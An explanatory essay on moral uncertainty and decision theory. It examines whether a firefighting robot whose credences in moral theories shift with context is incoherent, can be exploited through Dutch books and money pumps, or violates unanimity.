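# Moral credences that change with context: incoherence and exploitability

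## Moral credences, bets and swaps: the basic ideas

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about what is right or good rather than about the facts. A doctor may know exactly what a drug will do for a chimpanzee and still not know how much the chimpanzee's welfare matters. Philosophers usually describe such a person as dividing belief among several moral theories, and ask how that person should act. A person, or a machine built to respect several moral outlooks, may divide belief differently in different settings, favoring one theory in one setting and its rival in another.

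Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, describe such a machine. A firefighting robot enters a burning hospital in a country under military blockade. There is a fire in a room of insulin that dozens of patients may need and another in a room with an unconscious patient, and the robot can fight only one. It weighs two moral theories. Under utilitarianism, the right action is the one whose consequences do most for everyone's well-being. The deontological theory here is a single rule, to fight the fire where someone is in immediate danger. Utilitarianism starts with a weight of 0.6, a figure meant for simplified simulations. In the actual hospital, the robot has too little time and computing power to predict how long the blockade will last, so the weight of the utilitarian verdict on the insulin drops to about 0.13.

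A trader who deals with the robot in both settings and knows both figures might profit from that drop by buying cheaply in one setting what the robot values highly in the other. We need some ideas from decision theory to judge whether the robot can be exploited in this way, and whether that would be a fault in the robot.

### Averaging over moral theories

A moral theory here is a view that gives each available action a number, its choiceworthiness, that shows how strongly the theory favours it. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, define choiceworthiness as the strength of the reasons for choosing an option. An agent's moral credence in a theory is its degree of belief, from 0 to 1, that the theory is right, and its credences in all the theories add up to 1. Szabo and Modgil mostly use the term for the share of people in a group who hold the theory. A robot that acts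 on a 60 per cent share makes the same calculation as a person who is 60 per cent confident, though the charge of irrational belief applies less well to a share of a group than to a person.

The most widely discussed way to act on such a mixture is to pick the action with the highest expected choiceworthiness, which is the average of its choiceworthiness over the theories, weighted by credence:

EC(a) = Σₜ c(t) × t(a)

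Here c(t) is the credence in theory t, and t(a) is the number that t gives to action a. Suppose utilitarianism gives the insulin room 10 and the patient's room 2, while deontology gives them 0 and 6. Suppose also that the lower credence covers both rooms. (Szabo and Modgil lower it only for the insulin, through a rule they call an adjustment function.)

| | Utilitarianism | Deontology | EC with credence 0.6 in utilitarianism | EC with credence 0.13 |
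|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin room | 10 | 0 | 6.0 | 1.3 |
| Patient's room | 2 | 6 | 3.6 | 5.48 |

With the first set of credences the robot saves the insulin, since 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, and with the second it saves the patient. Its choice changes when its credence in utilitarianism passes 3/7, or about 0.43.

Many shifts cross no such line. In *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, MacAskill and Ord (2018) imagine a doctor, Susan, with one vial of medicine and two dying patients, a woman and a chimpanzee. If the woman gets the whole vial, she has a welfare of 50 and the chimpanzee dies. If the chimpanzee gets it all, it has a welfare of 100 and the woman dies. If Susan splits the vial, each has a welfare of 49. Susan has a credence of 0.5 that only human welfare counts and 0.5 that the chimpanzee's welfare counts equally. Splitting is second best on both theories, but its expected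 choiceworthiness is 73.5, compared with 50 for each of the other options. It remains the best choice as long as her credence that the chimpanzee's welfare counts equally is between about 0.02 and 0.96. That credence could therefore move back and forth between 0.6 and 0.13 without changing how she treats the patients.

### Do the theories share a scale?

All these sums assume that a unit of choiceworthiness is the same size in every theory, and the robot's choice can depend on that assumption. If we multiply deontology's column in the robot's table by three, the patient's room gets 18 in that column. At a credence of 0.6, the patient's room then has the higher total, 8.4 to 6. The robot changes rooms even though its credences and each theory's ranking of the rooms are the same as before.

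Hedden (2016), in *Does MITE Make Right?*, argues that there is no principled way to fix the units. A theory of value typically ranks outcomes and gambles, and any numbers that represent the ranking still represent it when they are all multiplied by the same positive constant. Hedden's example is a policy that would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion and halve average happiness. The agent is unsure whether to rank worlds by total or average happiness. If both theories are measured in the obvious units, the policy has the higher expected value unless the agent is more than 99.9999999916 per cent confident in the average view. Multiplying the average view's numbers by a larger constant only moves the point at which one theory overwhelms the other.

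Others side with Hedden. MacAskill and colleagues list James Hudson, Edward Gracely, and Johan Gustafsson with Olle Torpman as holding that theories are never comparable in this way, and John Broome as holding that they almost never are. MacAskill and colleagues begin their reply with cases where the comparison looks easy. Two forms of utilitarianism that differ only over animals can share a unit, because saving a human life matters equally on both. Susan's two theories are of this kind, but the robot's are not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, looking for common ground in this way helps little in comparing utilitarianism with a Kantian ethics. Kantians do not, after all, hold that murder is ten times as wrong as lying. MacAskill and Ord accept that expected choiceworthiness is undefined where theories lack quantities or a common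 unit.

The trader is still a problem if we reject the common scale. Some of the sceptics have defended a rule called My Favourite Theory, under which the agent follows whichever theory it finds most credible and so never compares units. A robot that follows this rule still saves the insulin at a credence of 0.6 and the patient at 0.13.

### Bets that lose whatever happens

A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent, that together lose money however things turn out. Someone might have a credence of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and also 0.6 that it will not. The usual assumption is that a person with credence 0.6 in a claim will pay up to 60p for a ticket worth £1 if the claim is true. So this person buys a rain ticket and a no-rain ticket for 60p each. Only one will pay out, so they spend £1.20 and get back £1. If both credences were 0.4, the bookmaker would instead buy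 the two tickets from them for 80p in total and collect £1.

The misfit can be harder to spot. The blog post *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* (2019) describes Joachim, who is 60 per cent confident that Sarah is both an astrophysicist and a climate activist, but only 30 per cent confident that Sarah is an astrophysicist. Joachim will pay £50 for a £100 bet on the first claim and sell a £100 bet on the second for £40, which leaves Joachim £10 down at once. If Sarah is both, the two payouts cancel. If Sarah is an astrophysicist but not an activist, Joachim owes another £100. Joachim therefore loses at least £10 in every case.

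Credences that obey the laws of probability are safe from this. Someone with credence 0.6 in rain and 0.4 in no rain pays £1 for the pair of tickets and gets £1 back, and no other finite set of bets at the person's own prices guarantees a loss either. *Dutch Book Arguments*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reports that John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman each proved the general result in 1955. The robot's credences add up to 1 both in the simulation (0.6 and 0.4) and in the corridor (0.13 and 0.87), so a bookmaker can guarantee a profit only by dealing with it in both settings.

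### Swaps that lead back to the start

A money pump exploits preferences instead of credences. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) opens with an example of a job candidate and a corrupt dean in 1955. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B an associate professorship at $5,500, and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, because the extra prestige outweighs a small loss of pay, but prefers C to A, because the pay gap is large. Starting with A, the candidate pays the dean $20 to swap it for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. The candidate now has the original contract and $60 less, and the dean can offer the same swaps again.

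A candidate who foresees the whole sequence can avoid exploitation. The last swap, from B back to A, will look attractive when it comes, so agreeing to the second swap means ending up with A and less money. C is better than that, so the candidate takes the first swap and stops.

Gustafsson therefore builds a version that exploits agents who plan ahead. The candidate again holds A, and the dean offers to end the matter at once for $20, with the candidate keeping A. If the candidate refuses, the dean will offer B in exchange for A, and if the candidate refuses that too, C in exchange for A. The candidate reasons backwards. At the last offer the candidate would take C, so the middle offer is in effect a choice between B and C, and the candidate would take B. The opening choice is therefore between A minus $20 and B, and the candidate pays $20 to keep a contract that was free. The payment is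 sensible given the candidate's preferences, but Gustafsson faults the cycle in those preferences that made it sensible. In these set-ups the preferences stay the same from the first offer to the last, unlike those of an agent whose moral credences change with context.

### Changing credences by learning

Credences ought to change sometimes, and conditionalization is the standard rule for how. An agent that learns E, and nothing more, should adopt as its new credence in A its old credence in A given E:

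c_new(A) = c_old(A | E) = c_old(A and E) / c_old(E)

Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 in rain tomorrow. They have a credence of 0.48 that the barometer will fall overnight and it will rain, 0.12 that it will fall and the day will stay dry, 0.12 that it will hold and it will rain, and 0.28 that it will hold and the day will stay dry. In the morning the barometer has fallen. The credence in a fall was 0.48 + 0.12 = 0.60, so the new credence in rain is 0.48 / 0.60 = 0.8. Had the barometer held, it would have been 0.12 / 0.40 = 0.3. The average of these two results, weighted by how likely each was, is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6, the original credence. Someone who updates this way can expect their credence to change, but not to rise or fall on average.

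### Three charges

Critics who use a Dutch book or a money pump against an agent may be making any of three complaints. Distinguishing them is useful because an agent can be open to one complaint but not another.

One charge is incoherence, meaning that the credences do not fit together. A person with credence 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain is incoherent even if nobody ever offers a bet. Ramsey, who started this line of argument in 1926, thought the deeper trouble was that such a person's choice "would depend on the precise form in which the options were offered him". Incoherence over time is harder to establish. Holding different credences on different days is not inconsistent in itself, since learning changes credences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is a tension when an agent plans in advance to respond to some piece of evidence in a way that departs from its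 present conditional credences. So the robot's having a credence of 0.6 in one place and 0.13 in another is not enough to show that it is incoherent.

Exploitability concerns what somebody else could do to the agent, so it depends on who is around, what they know, and whether the agent will deal with them. An incoherent agent can refuse to bet. It might even meet a bookmaker who reverses every bet that would exploit it, giving it a sure gain. Alan Hájek used this possibility to construct a mock "Czech Book" argument for incoherence. Sensible people also lose money to traders who know more than they do, so Gustafsson counts a money pump against an agent only if the agent knew the whole set-up beforehand.

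To charge an agent with self-defeat is to say that its separate choices add up to something worse, by its own standards, than another set of choices it could have made. This can happen without a trader. The blog post about Joachim also describes a buyer who believes that a car is two years old and that it has done 200,000 miles. The buyer pays £5,000 for the car, looking only at its age, and then sells it for £500, looking only at its mileage. There is nothing wrong with holding both beliefs, but the buyer loses £4,500 because each decision uses only part of what the buyer believes. Rules for moral uncertainty can fail in a similar way. Gustafsson once defended My Favourite Theory but has since given it up, because it can recommend a series of choices that is worse in expectation than an available alternative according to every theory the agent takes seriously.

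## How context changes the weight of a moral theory

Szabo and Modgil envisage a survey as the source of the firefighting robot's starting credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism. Researchers would put simulated dilemmas to many people, infer from the answers what each person values, and combine the results into one set of values for the machine. One model for this is the Moral Machine experiment, a large survey about whom a self-driving car should spare. Simulated dilemmas leave out much of what a machine will meet in use, such as how long it has to think. Szabo and Modgil therefore argue that the machine should adjust the survey's weights on the spot, and they set out a formal way of doing so.

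### Four reasons to adjust

They name four kinds of circumstance that could change how much a theory's verdict should count, without claiming that the list is complete.

The relevant context in the hospital is a shortage of time and computing power. Szabo and Modgil assume that a machine needs little computation to apply rules but a lot to calculate consequences. Possible courses of action multiply quickly, and predicting their effects takes more work when the facts are uncertain or other agents are involved. Their robot forecasts that the blockade will last and concludes that saving the insulin will save the most lives. A longer analysis would have shown that the blockade would probably end fairly soon. The mistake undermines the utilitarian case for saving the insulin but does not affect the rule about people in immediate danger.

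Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, uses a salad bar to show how long such calculations can take. Thirty ingredients allow 1,073,741,823 possible salads, and if the flavours interact, someone who judged one salad per second would need about 34 years to find the best. But Stenseke finds similar obstacles in rule-based ethics, for example when rules are very general or their terms need interpreting. The robot's rule is quick to apply because it is a single simple rule, and a fuller deontology might do no better than utilitarianism when time is short. Szabo and Modgil acknowledge that this is disputed.

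Uncertainty can also reduce a theory's weight. Doubt about the facts, or about whether an action will work as intended, may affect both kinds of theory, but doubt about more remote effects counts mainly against utilitarianism. For example, in the trolley problem, steering a runaway trolley away from five people kills one, but the five might be escaped murderers and the one a scientist close to a medical breakthrough.

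Some evidence suggests that people respond to this kind of doubt. Kortenkamp and Moore (2014), in *Ethics Under Uncertainty*, gave 140 college students dilemmas in which killing one person would save many. The students rated the killing as less appropriate and less moral when its consequences were uncertain. In a follow-up experiment, neither a change in expected value nor a wish to avoid the worst case fully explained the difference. But the students were rating actions, so we cannot tell whether they trusted utilitarianism less or wanted more certainty before anyone was killed.

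Szabo and Modgil would give rule-based theories less weight in novel situations, because rules can fail in cases their writers did not foresee. A ban on vehicles in a park protects pedestrians, but whoever wrote it was not thinking of an ambulance coming for an injured person. Similarly, a rescue robot that literally applied Isaac Asimov's law against letting a human come to harm might stop a bystander from cutting open a victim's windpipe to help them breathe. An emergency is likely to be both novel and rushed, so novelty will often lower the weight of rule-based theories while the shortage of time raises it.

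The last factor is supererogation, the idea that an action can be good without being morally required. Suppose people in a survey say that a self-driving car in a tunnel should swerve into the wall, probably killing its passenger, to avoid killing three pedestrians. But the real tunnel is wide enough for the car to scrape along the wall instead, which might injure the passenger and seriously injure one pedestrian. Szabo and Modgil suggest that the full swerve is still the best option for a utilitarian but is now more than morality requires, and that credence in the utilitarian verdict should arguably fall. This is the least convincing of the four factors, because the extra option may change what the car is obliged to do but does not make the utilitarian calculation less reliable.

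### From starting credences to adjusted ones

Szabo and Modgil turn each factor into a contextual feature, a function g that gives every pair of an action and a theory a number above 0 and no higher than 1. A low number means that the theory's verdict on that action should count for less in this context. They exclude 0 so that no feature can silence a theory completely. An adjustment function combines these features with the starting credences and returns a separate set of credences for each action. Their main example, called prod, multiplies everything together:

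c_x(t) = α × g₁(x, t) × g₂(x, t) × … × c(t)

Here c(t) is the starting credence in theory t, and c_x(t) is the adjusted credence the robot uses to evaluate action x. The constant α makes the adjusted credences for x add up to 1.

In the hospital, the only feature is the shortage of time and computing power. Its value is 0.1 for utilitarianism's verdict on the insulin room and 1 for everything else, since the robot can predict even in a hurry that entering the patient's room will save one person. For the insulin room, utilitarianism gets 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 and deontology gets 1 × 0.4 = 0.4. Dividing each by their total, 0.46, gives about 0.13 and 0.87. For the patient's room, the credences stay at 0.6 and 0.4. The robot therefore uses two different credences in utilitarianism within a single decision.

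Their other function, mini, takes the smallest of the starting credence and the features for each theory, then scales the results to add up to 1. For the insulin room this gives 0.1 and 0.4, which become 0.2 and 0.8. The two functions differ more when a context affects both theories equally. If the feature is 0.1 for each theory, prod leaves the credences at 0.6 and 0.4, but mini makes them 0.5 and 0.5, so the difference from the survey is lost.

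The robot then calculates expected choiceworthiness as usual, but with each action's own credences. Szabo and Modgil suppose that going to the insulin room has a choiceworthiness of 1 under utilitarianism and 0 under deontology, and that going to the patient's room has 0 and 3. With prod, the insulin room scores 0.13 and the patient's room scores 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, so the robot saves the patient. It would have done so without the adjustment too, because the insulin room would have scored only 0.6.

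With the choiceworthiness numbers we gave the rooms earlier, the adjustment changes the outcome. It lowers the insulin room's score from 6 to 1.3, below the other room's 3.6.

Szabo and Modgil do not claim that people adjust their credences by either function, or that they should, so a fault in prod is not necessarily a fault in the idea that context matters. They do defend a surprising result that holds for both functions.

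### Overruling every theory at once

An agent that uses prod or mini can choose an action that every theory ranks below another available action. This breaks the unanimity principle, also known as the weak Pareto principle.

The unanimity principle is close to the reason for weighing moral theories at all. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Jane, who would enjoy foie gras and vegetarian risotto equally. She takes seriously both a view on which animal welfare has no moral value, so either dish is fine, and a view on which it has moral value, so the risotto is better. They think it would clearly be inappropriate for Jane to choose the foie gras, and cases like this are one of their two main arguments that there are norms for acting under moral uncertainty. The unanimity principle is weaker than this judgment about Jane, because it applies only when every theory favours the same action and none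 is indifferent.

Szabo and Modgil show how the principle can fail with a second version of the hospital case, in which the robot has even less computing power. Its two theories are now act utilitarianism, which calculates the consequences of every action, and two-level utilitarianism, which follows rules where it has them and calculates where it does not. The two-level theory has a rule about saving lives that covers the patient but no rule that covers the insulin. The feature is 0.1 wherever a theory has to calculate and 1 where it can use the rule. With prod, the results are:

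| | Credence for insulin room | Choiceworthiness of insulin room | Credence for patient's room | Choiceworthiness of patient's room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 0.6 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 0.4 | 4 | 0.87 | 3 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | | 2.2 | | 2.61 |

The insulin room scores one point higher under both theories, yet the robot goes to the patient. If the robot used the same credences for both rooms, the insulin room would always score one point higher. The scores would be 2.2 to 1.2 with the starting credences, for example, and 3.61 to 2.61 with credences of 0.13 and 0.87.

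With mini, the robot would respect unanimity here. The credences would be 0.5 and 0.5 for the insulin room and 0.2 and 0.8 for the patient's room, and the insulin room would win by 2.5 to 2.4. But Szabo and Modgil use two properties to prove that mini must also break the principle in some contexts.

An adjustment function is context-surjective if, for any starting credences and any adjusted credences chosen separately for each action, some context turns the former into the latter. For example, prod moves the credences for the patient's room from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.01 and 0.99 when the features are about 0.0067 and 1, and mini does so when they are 0.004 and 0.396.

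Inter-theoretic responsiveness is a condition on the rule that ranks actions. If one theory gives a higher number to action a than another theory gives to action b, the rule must rank a above b for at least some set of adjusted credences. Expected choiceworthiness meets this condition, because we can put nearly all the adjusted credence for a on the first theory and nearly all the adjusted credence for b on the second.

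Both theories rank the insulin room higher, but two-level utilitarianism gives the patient's room 3, which is more than the 1 that act utilitarianism gives the insulin room. So responsiveness guarantees that some credences put the patient's room ahead. For example, a credence of 0.99 in two-level utilitarianism for the patient's room and 0.99 in act utilitarianism for the insulin room gives 2.97 against 1.03. Context surjectivity guarantees that some context produces those credences, and in that context the robot chooses the patient's room even though both theories rank it lower. The same proof works for any responsive rule combined with any context-surjective adjustment function.

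The theorem allows contexts that no real machine would meet, so on its own it shows only that unanimity can fail. The hospital case shows that it can fail in a realistic context.

It is tempting to conclude that any agent whose credences depend on context will have this problem, but that would be wrong. If the agent uses the same credences for every action in a given context, the difference between two actions is

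EC(a) − EC(b) = Σₜ c(t) × [t(a) − t(b)]

When every theory favours a, every term in the sum is positive, so a must rank highest. An agent whose credences change between contexts, but not between actions within a context, will therefore respect unanimity in each separate choice. It can violate unanimity only through the combined result of several choices.

The failure in the hospital also depends on an assumption about how the theories compare. Besides a common unit, MacAskill and colleagues describe level comparisons, which are judgments about whether an option stands higher on one theory than an option does on another. They leave these aside, and averaging with a single set of credences does not need them, because adding the same amount to all of one theory's numbers raises every action's average equally.

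This is no longer true when the credences differ by action. Suppose we subtract 3 from both of the two-level theory's numbers. It still favours the insulin room by one point, but its numbers are now 1 and 0, the same as act utilitarianism's, so the robot goes to the insulin room by 1 to 0. The robot's original choice of the patient therefore depends on assuming that the levels are meaningful, as well as the differences between them. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023), which developed the framework that Szabo and Modgil build on, assumes that levels, units and zero points are all comparable across theories. Someone who accepts only that the theories share a unit has no reason to send the robot to the patient.

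### A harmless statistical effect?

Szabo and Modgil argue that the violation is not a problem. They regard it as a version of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group disappears or reverses when we combine the groups. Their example is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, where men were more likely than women to be admitted overall. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021), the researchers who studied the data found no bias towards men in any individual department. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants.

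The same entry gives an example with figures from Edward Simpson's 1951 paper. In a medical trial, 61 per cent of treated men recovered, compared with 57 per cent of untreated men. Among women, the figures were 44 and 40 per cent. Yet the overall recovery rate was 50 per cent for both treated and untreated patients, because women recovered less often than men and made up 27 of the 40 treated patients but only 5 of the 12 untreated ones.

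The hospital case has the same arithmetic as Simpson's paradox. The two moral theories correspond to men and women, and the two rooms correspond to treatment and no treatment. The insulin room does better under each theory, but the robot averages over the theories with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 for one room and 0.13 and 0.87 for the other. If the weights were the same for both options, no reversal could happen in either case. The comparison therefore explains well how the robot can reject the room that both theories favor.

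But the robot has to decide which room to enter, and a doctor who understood the trial would not be guided by the overall rates. The treatment improves the chances of both men and women and does not change anyone's sex, so the doctor should offer it. Pearl (2013), in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox*, separates the reversal, which is a harmless fact about proportions, from the question of which figures to act on. The answer depends on what causes what, which the figures alone do not show.

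In *The Sure-Thing Principle* (2016), Pearl states a condition under which such a reversal should never affect a decision. If you would prefer one action to another if you knew B was true, and also if you knew B was false, then you should prefer it when you do not know, provided that your choice does not change the probability of B.

Richard Jeffrey's variation on an example from Leonard Savage shows why the proviso matters. Savage, who introduced the principle in 1954, described a businessman who would buy a property whichever party won an election, and who should therefore buy it before the result is known. In Jeffrey's version, buying early would help a disastrous candidate for mayor to win, so the businessman might sensibly wait, even though buying would be a good deal after either result.

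Now let B be the claim that two-level utilitarianism is right. Entering the patient's room does not make B any more likely. If the robot's numbers are its credences in the theories, Pearl's condition holds and the robot should save the insulin. The doctor who understands the trial relies on the separate figures for men and women. The equivalent for the robot would be to rely on the two theories' separate verdicts, which agree.

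Other reasons to question unanimity do not help much here. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, suggest letting theories vote when we do not know how to compare them. They point out that by Arrow's theorem a deterministic voting system can satisfy both unanimity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives only if it is a dictatorship, so designers usually violate one of the two conditions where it does least harm. But averaging with a single set of credences satisfies unanimity. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) is part of an economics literature on why unanimity can lead to unacceptable conclusions when people differ in their beliefs as well as their preferences, but the robot's two theories rely on a single forecast about the blockade.

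That shared forecast suggests a better defence of the robot. Both theories favour the insulin only because the robot hurriedly predicted that the blockade would last, so an error in that prediction would affect both. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that the insulin room is better. With more time to calculate, the robot might have found that both theories favour the patient.

This is a good reason to distrust the numbers for the insulin room, but prod does not use it. The two features of 0.1 for that room cancel out when the credences are scaled to add up to 1, so the room gets 2.2, the same as if the calculations had been perfect. The patient's room wins because the rule shifts weight towards the theory that gives it a higher number. A more direct remedy would be to correct the doubtful numbers and leave the credences alone.

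### What the adjusted numbers measure

Whether the robot is doing anything wrong depends partly on what the adjusted numbers represent. The starting credences may be shares of a population or one person's degrees of belief, but Szabo and Modgil often justify changing them by how reliable a theory's verdict is in a particular situation, which is a third quantity.

If the numbers are degrees of belief, the robot is incoherent even if no one offers it a bet. Utilitarianism is either right or not, so the robot cannot sensibly be 13 per cent confident in it when thinking about one room and 60 per cent confident when thinking about the other. A lack of computing power is also not an obvious reason to think a moral theory is false.

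We can explain Szabo and Modgil's example of a personal shift in credence without assuming any change of moral belief. Sally is using an AI assistant to plan a holiday, and prefers Malaga to Lanzarote because of its smaller carbon footprint. The assistant reminds her that she has previously favoured places with better-value hotels. She replies that sustainability matters more this time, because the weather will be good and she will hardly be in the hotel. Szabo and Modgil describe this as a higher credence in the consequentialist argument. But Sally's reason is that the hotel matters less on this trip, not that one theory is more likely to be right, so we can represent it by changing the choiceworthiness of the two destinations.

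The numbers might be shares of a population. If so, 0.6 is easy to understand, but 0.13 is not, because support for utilitarianism doesn't fall between the survey and the robot's arrival in the corridor. We might interpret 0.13 as the share of people who would want the robot to follow the utilitarian verdict on the insulin if they knew how little time it had. Researchers could find that share by asking people, but not by multiplying 0.6 by 0.1.

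Szabo and colleagues objected to averaging partly because a theory supported by 1 per cent of the people affected could determine what a robot did. Whoever sets the contextual features has a similar power, because a context-surjective function can turn any majority into a minority.

Third, the numbers may measure how far the robot can rely on each theory's verdict in its current situation. This reading fits the shortage of time and the uncertainty about consequences, but not supererogation. It also avoids the charge of incoherence, since a method can be reliable for one question and unreliable for another. But measures of reliability need not add up to 1. Two theories can both be unreliable about the same room, and scaling the numbers to add up to 1 hides this. A robot that kept credence and reliability separate could hold a steady credence of 0.6 that utilitarianism is right while trusting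 its own utilitarian calculations very little. It would then have no reason to change its betting price for utilitarianism when it moved from one room to the other.

But renaming the numbers does not change how the robot uses them. If it still ranks the rooms by the adjusted totals, a trader may be able to charge it for swaps when the ranking reverses.

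## Betting against an agent whose moral credences differ between contexts

Suppose the firefighting robot's moral credences are genuine degrees of belief, and it will buy or sell a ticket on any claim at a price that matches its credence. One such ticket pays £1 if utilitarianism is right and nothing otherwise. The robot values this ticket at 60p in one context and 13p in another, and it learns nothing between the two that bears on whether utilitarianism is right.

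A trader sells the robot the ticket for 60p in the first context and buys it back for 13p in the second:

| | Utilitarianism is right | Utilitarianism is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Robot buys the ticket for 60p | +40p | −60p |
| Robot sells the ticket for 13p | −87p | +13p |
| Total | −47p | −47p |

The robot loses 47p either way. The trader could also start in the second context, buying a ticket from the robot for 13p and selling it back for 60p in the first. If the robot keeps moving between the two contexts, it loses £4.70 over ten rounds.

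A trader can profit from any gap between the agent's prices. The loss is the gap multiplied by the stake, so an agent that moves only from 0.60 to 0.59 loses 1p on a £1 ticket and £10 on a £1,000 ticket. Many shifts that don't change an agent's choices therefore still cost it money in bets. Susan, the doctor with one vial of medicine, can move between credences of 0.6 and 0.13 without treating either patient differently, but a trader could take 47p from her on a £1 ticket each time.

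### What the trader has to know

An agent can coherently change the price at which they will trade a bet when they get new evidence. Mahtani (2015), in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, describes someone whose credence that the day's cricket will be cancelled is 1/2 in the morning and 3/4 by lunchtime. A bookmaker who paid this person 50p for a ticket worth £1 if the match was cancelled, then sold it back for 75p, would gain 25p whatever happened to the match. But the person may have raised their credence because dark clouds had gathered. If the sky had cleared, the price would have fallen and the same two trades would have lost the bookmaker money. Only someone who knew in the morning how the credence would change could have counted on the 25p.

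Mahtani therefore lets the bookmaker see the agent's credences at each moment, but not in advance. A set of bets shows incoherence only if the bookmaker can plan it without risk.

The trader can meet this standard when dealing with the robot. An adjustment function such as prod fixes the robot's credences for every context, so someone who knows the function and the robot's route can calculate both prices beforehand, and so can the robot. If the robot is already certain it will enter the second context, it learns nothing by arriving, so conditionalization would leave its credence at 0.60.

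### Two prices at the same moment

In the hospital corridor the trader does not have to wait, because prod gives the robot a credence of 0.13 in utilitarianism for the insulin room and 0.60 for the patient's room. If the robot prices tickets by the credence it is using at the time, the trader can buy one while the robot considers the insulin and sell one while it considers the patient. The profit is again 47p, and the robot has no interval in which it could have learned anything.

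The trader could also sell the robot two different tickets. While evaluating the patient's room, the robot pays 60p for a ticket on utilitarianism being right. While evaluating the insulin room, it pays 87p for a ticket on utilitarianism being wrong. It spends £1.47 and gets back £1 either way. The robot's credences add up to 1 in each room, but the trader has used one credence from each. Brad Armendt calls this kind of fault "divided-mind" inconsistency, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains as giving conflicting evaluations to the same option.

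Treating the robot's two numbers as conditional credences could remove the incoherence, but it would not justify the difference between them, because entering a room is not evidence about which moral theory is right. On this reading, the robot's credence in utilitarianism is 0.13 given that it enters the insulin room and 0.60 given that it enters the patient's room.

The survey's figure of 0.60 for the robot's overall credence is also wrong unless the robot is certain to enter the patient's room. The overall credence would have to be an average of 0.13 and 0.60, weighted by how likely the robot is to enter each room. Otherwise, a trader can sell the robot an ordinary ticket on utilitarianism for 60p and arrange to buy it back for 13p if the robot enters the insulin room, a loss of 47p, or for 60p if it enters the patient's room, where it breaks even. A side bet on which room the robot enters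 would turn this into a sure loss.

### Lewis's book

The philosopher David Lewis used a side bet of this kind in an argument he wrote as a course handout in 1972 and later published as *Why Conditionalize?*. Paul Teller published the argument first, with Lewis's permission. The argument works even when neither the trader nor the agent knows which context will come next.

Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.5 in a moral theory, U, and a credence of 0.5 that it will be in an emergency, E. Its credence in U given E is also 0.5, so the agent considers an emergency irrelevant to whether U is right. Conditionalization would keep its credence in U at 0.5 in an emergency, but its policy is to lower it to 0.2.

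The trader first sells the agent a conditional ticket on U for 50p. It pays £1 if E occurs and U is right, and the trader refunds the 50p if E does not occur. The agent finds the price fair because its credence in U given E is 0.5. The trader could also build this deal from two ordinary tickets, one that pays £1 if E occurs and U is right, and another that pays 50p if E does not occur. The agent values each at 25p.

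At the same time, the trader offers an even bet on E, in which the agent wins 15p if E occurs and loses 15p if it does not. This bet is also fair by the agent's credences, since the agent thinks E is as likely as not to occur.

The trader then does nothing more unless E occurs. If it does, the agent follows its policy and now values the ticket on U at only 20p, so the trader buys it back at that price.

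| | E occurs | E does not occur |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional ticket on U | −50p | 0 (refund) |
| Ticket sold back | +20p | no sale |
| Even bet on E | +15p | −15p |
| Total | −15p | −15p |

Whether U is right makes no difference, because the agent never ends up holding the ticket. Without the bet on E, the agent would lose 30p in an emergency and nothing otherwise. With that bet, the trader gives back 15p in an emergency and collects 15p otherwise, so the agent loses 15p either way.

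The general formula for the loss on a £1 ticket is

loss = c(E) × |c(U | E) − c_E(U)|

where c_E(U) is the credence in U that the agent plans to adopt in E. Here it is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. If the agent thought an emergency unlikely, with a credence of 0.1, the trader would replace the even bet with a ticket that costs 3p and pays 30p if E occurs, and the agent would lose 3p either way. At the other extreme, an agent that is certain of E loses the whole gap, as the robot does when it loses 47p. A policy of raising the credence is no safer. If the agent planned to move to 0.8, it would sell the conditional ticket for 50p, buy it back for 80p, and lose 15p after the same bet on E.

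Bas van Fraassen noticed that the trader needs the agent to have settled on its policy beforehand. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, departing from conditionalization does not by itself expose an agent to this Dutch book, because the trader cannot plan the bets if the agent has no plan for changing its credences. An agent with an adjustment function is therefore easier to exploit than a person whose credences change with mood, since the function fixes the changes in advance.

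The agent must also be certain that it will learn whether E has occurred, and nothing more. In 2019 Gallow showed that when the possible pieces of evidence overlap, even an agent who conditionalizes can face a sure loss. Contexts can easily overlap. Suppose an agent knows that it is about to enter a situation that is rushed, novel or both, and gives a credence of 1/3 to each of "only rushed", "only novel" and "both". It will learn either that the situation is rushed or that it is novel, and nothing else. Either discovery rules out one possibility and raises the agent's credence in "both" from 1/3 to 1/2. So a trader can buy a ticket on "both" from the agent for about 33p beforehand and sell it back for 50p afterwards. We can preserve the argument for conditionalization by restricting the rule to cases where exactly one of the possible pieces of evidence must be true.

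### Why learning does not create a book

Under that restriction, an agent who conditionalizes is safe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the proof to Brian Skyrms, in 1987.

Comparing the agent in Lewis's book with a second agent shows why this holds. The second agent also has a credence of 0.5 in U and 0.5 in E, but its credence in U is 0.2 given E and 0.8 given not-E. In an emergency, its credence in U also moves from 0.5 to 0.2. But it will pay only 20p for the conditional ticket, so the trader gains nothing by buying the ticket back for 20p. If the trader instead sells it an ordinary ticket on U for 50p and buys that back later, the trader earns 30p if E occurs but loses 30p if E does not occur, because the price then rises to 80p.

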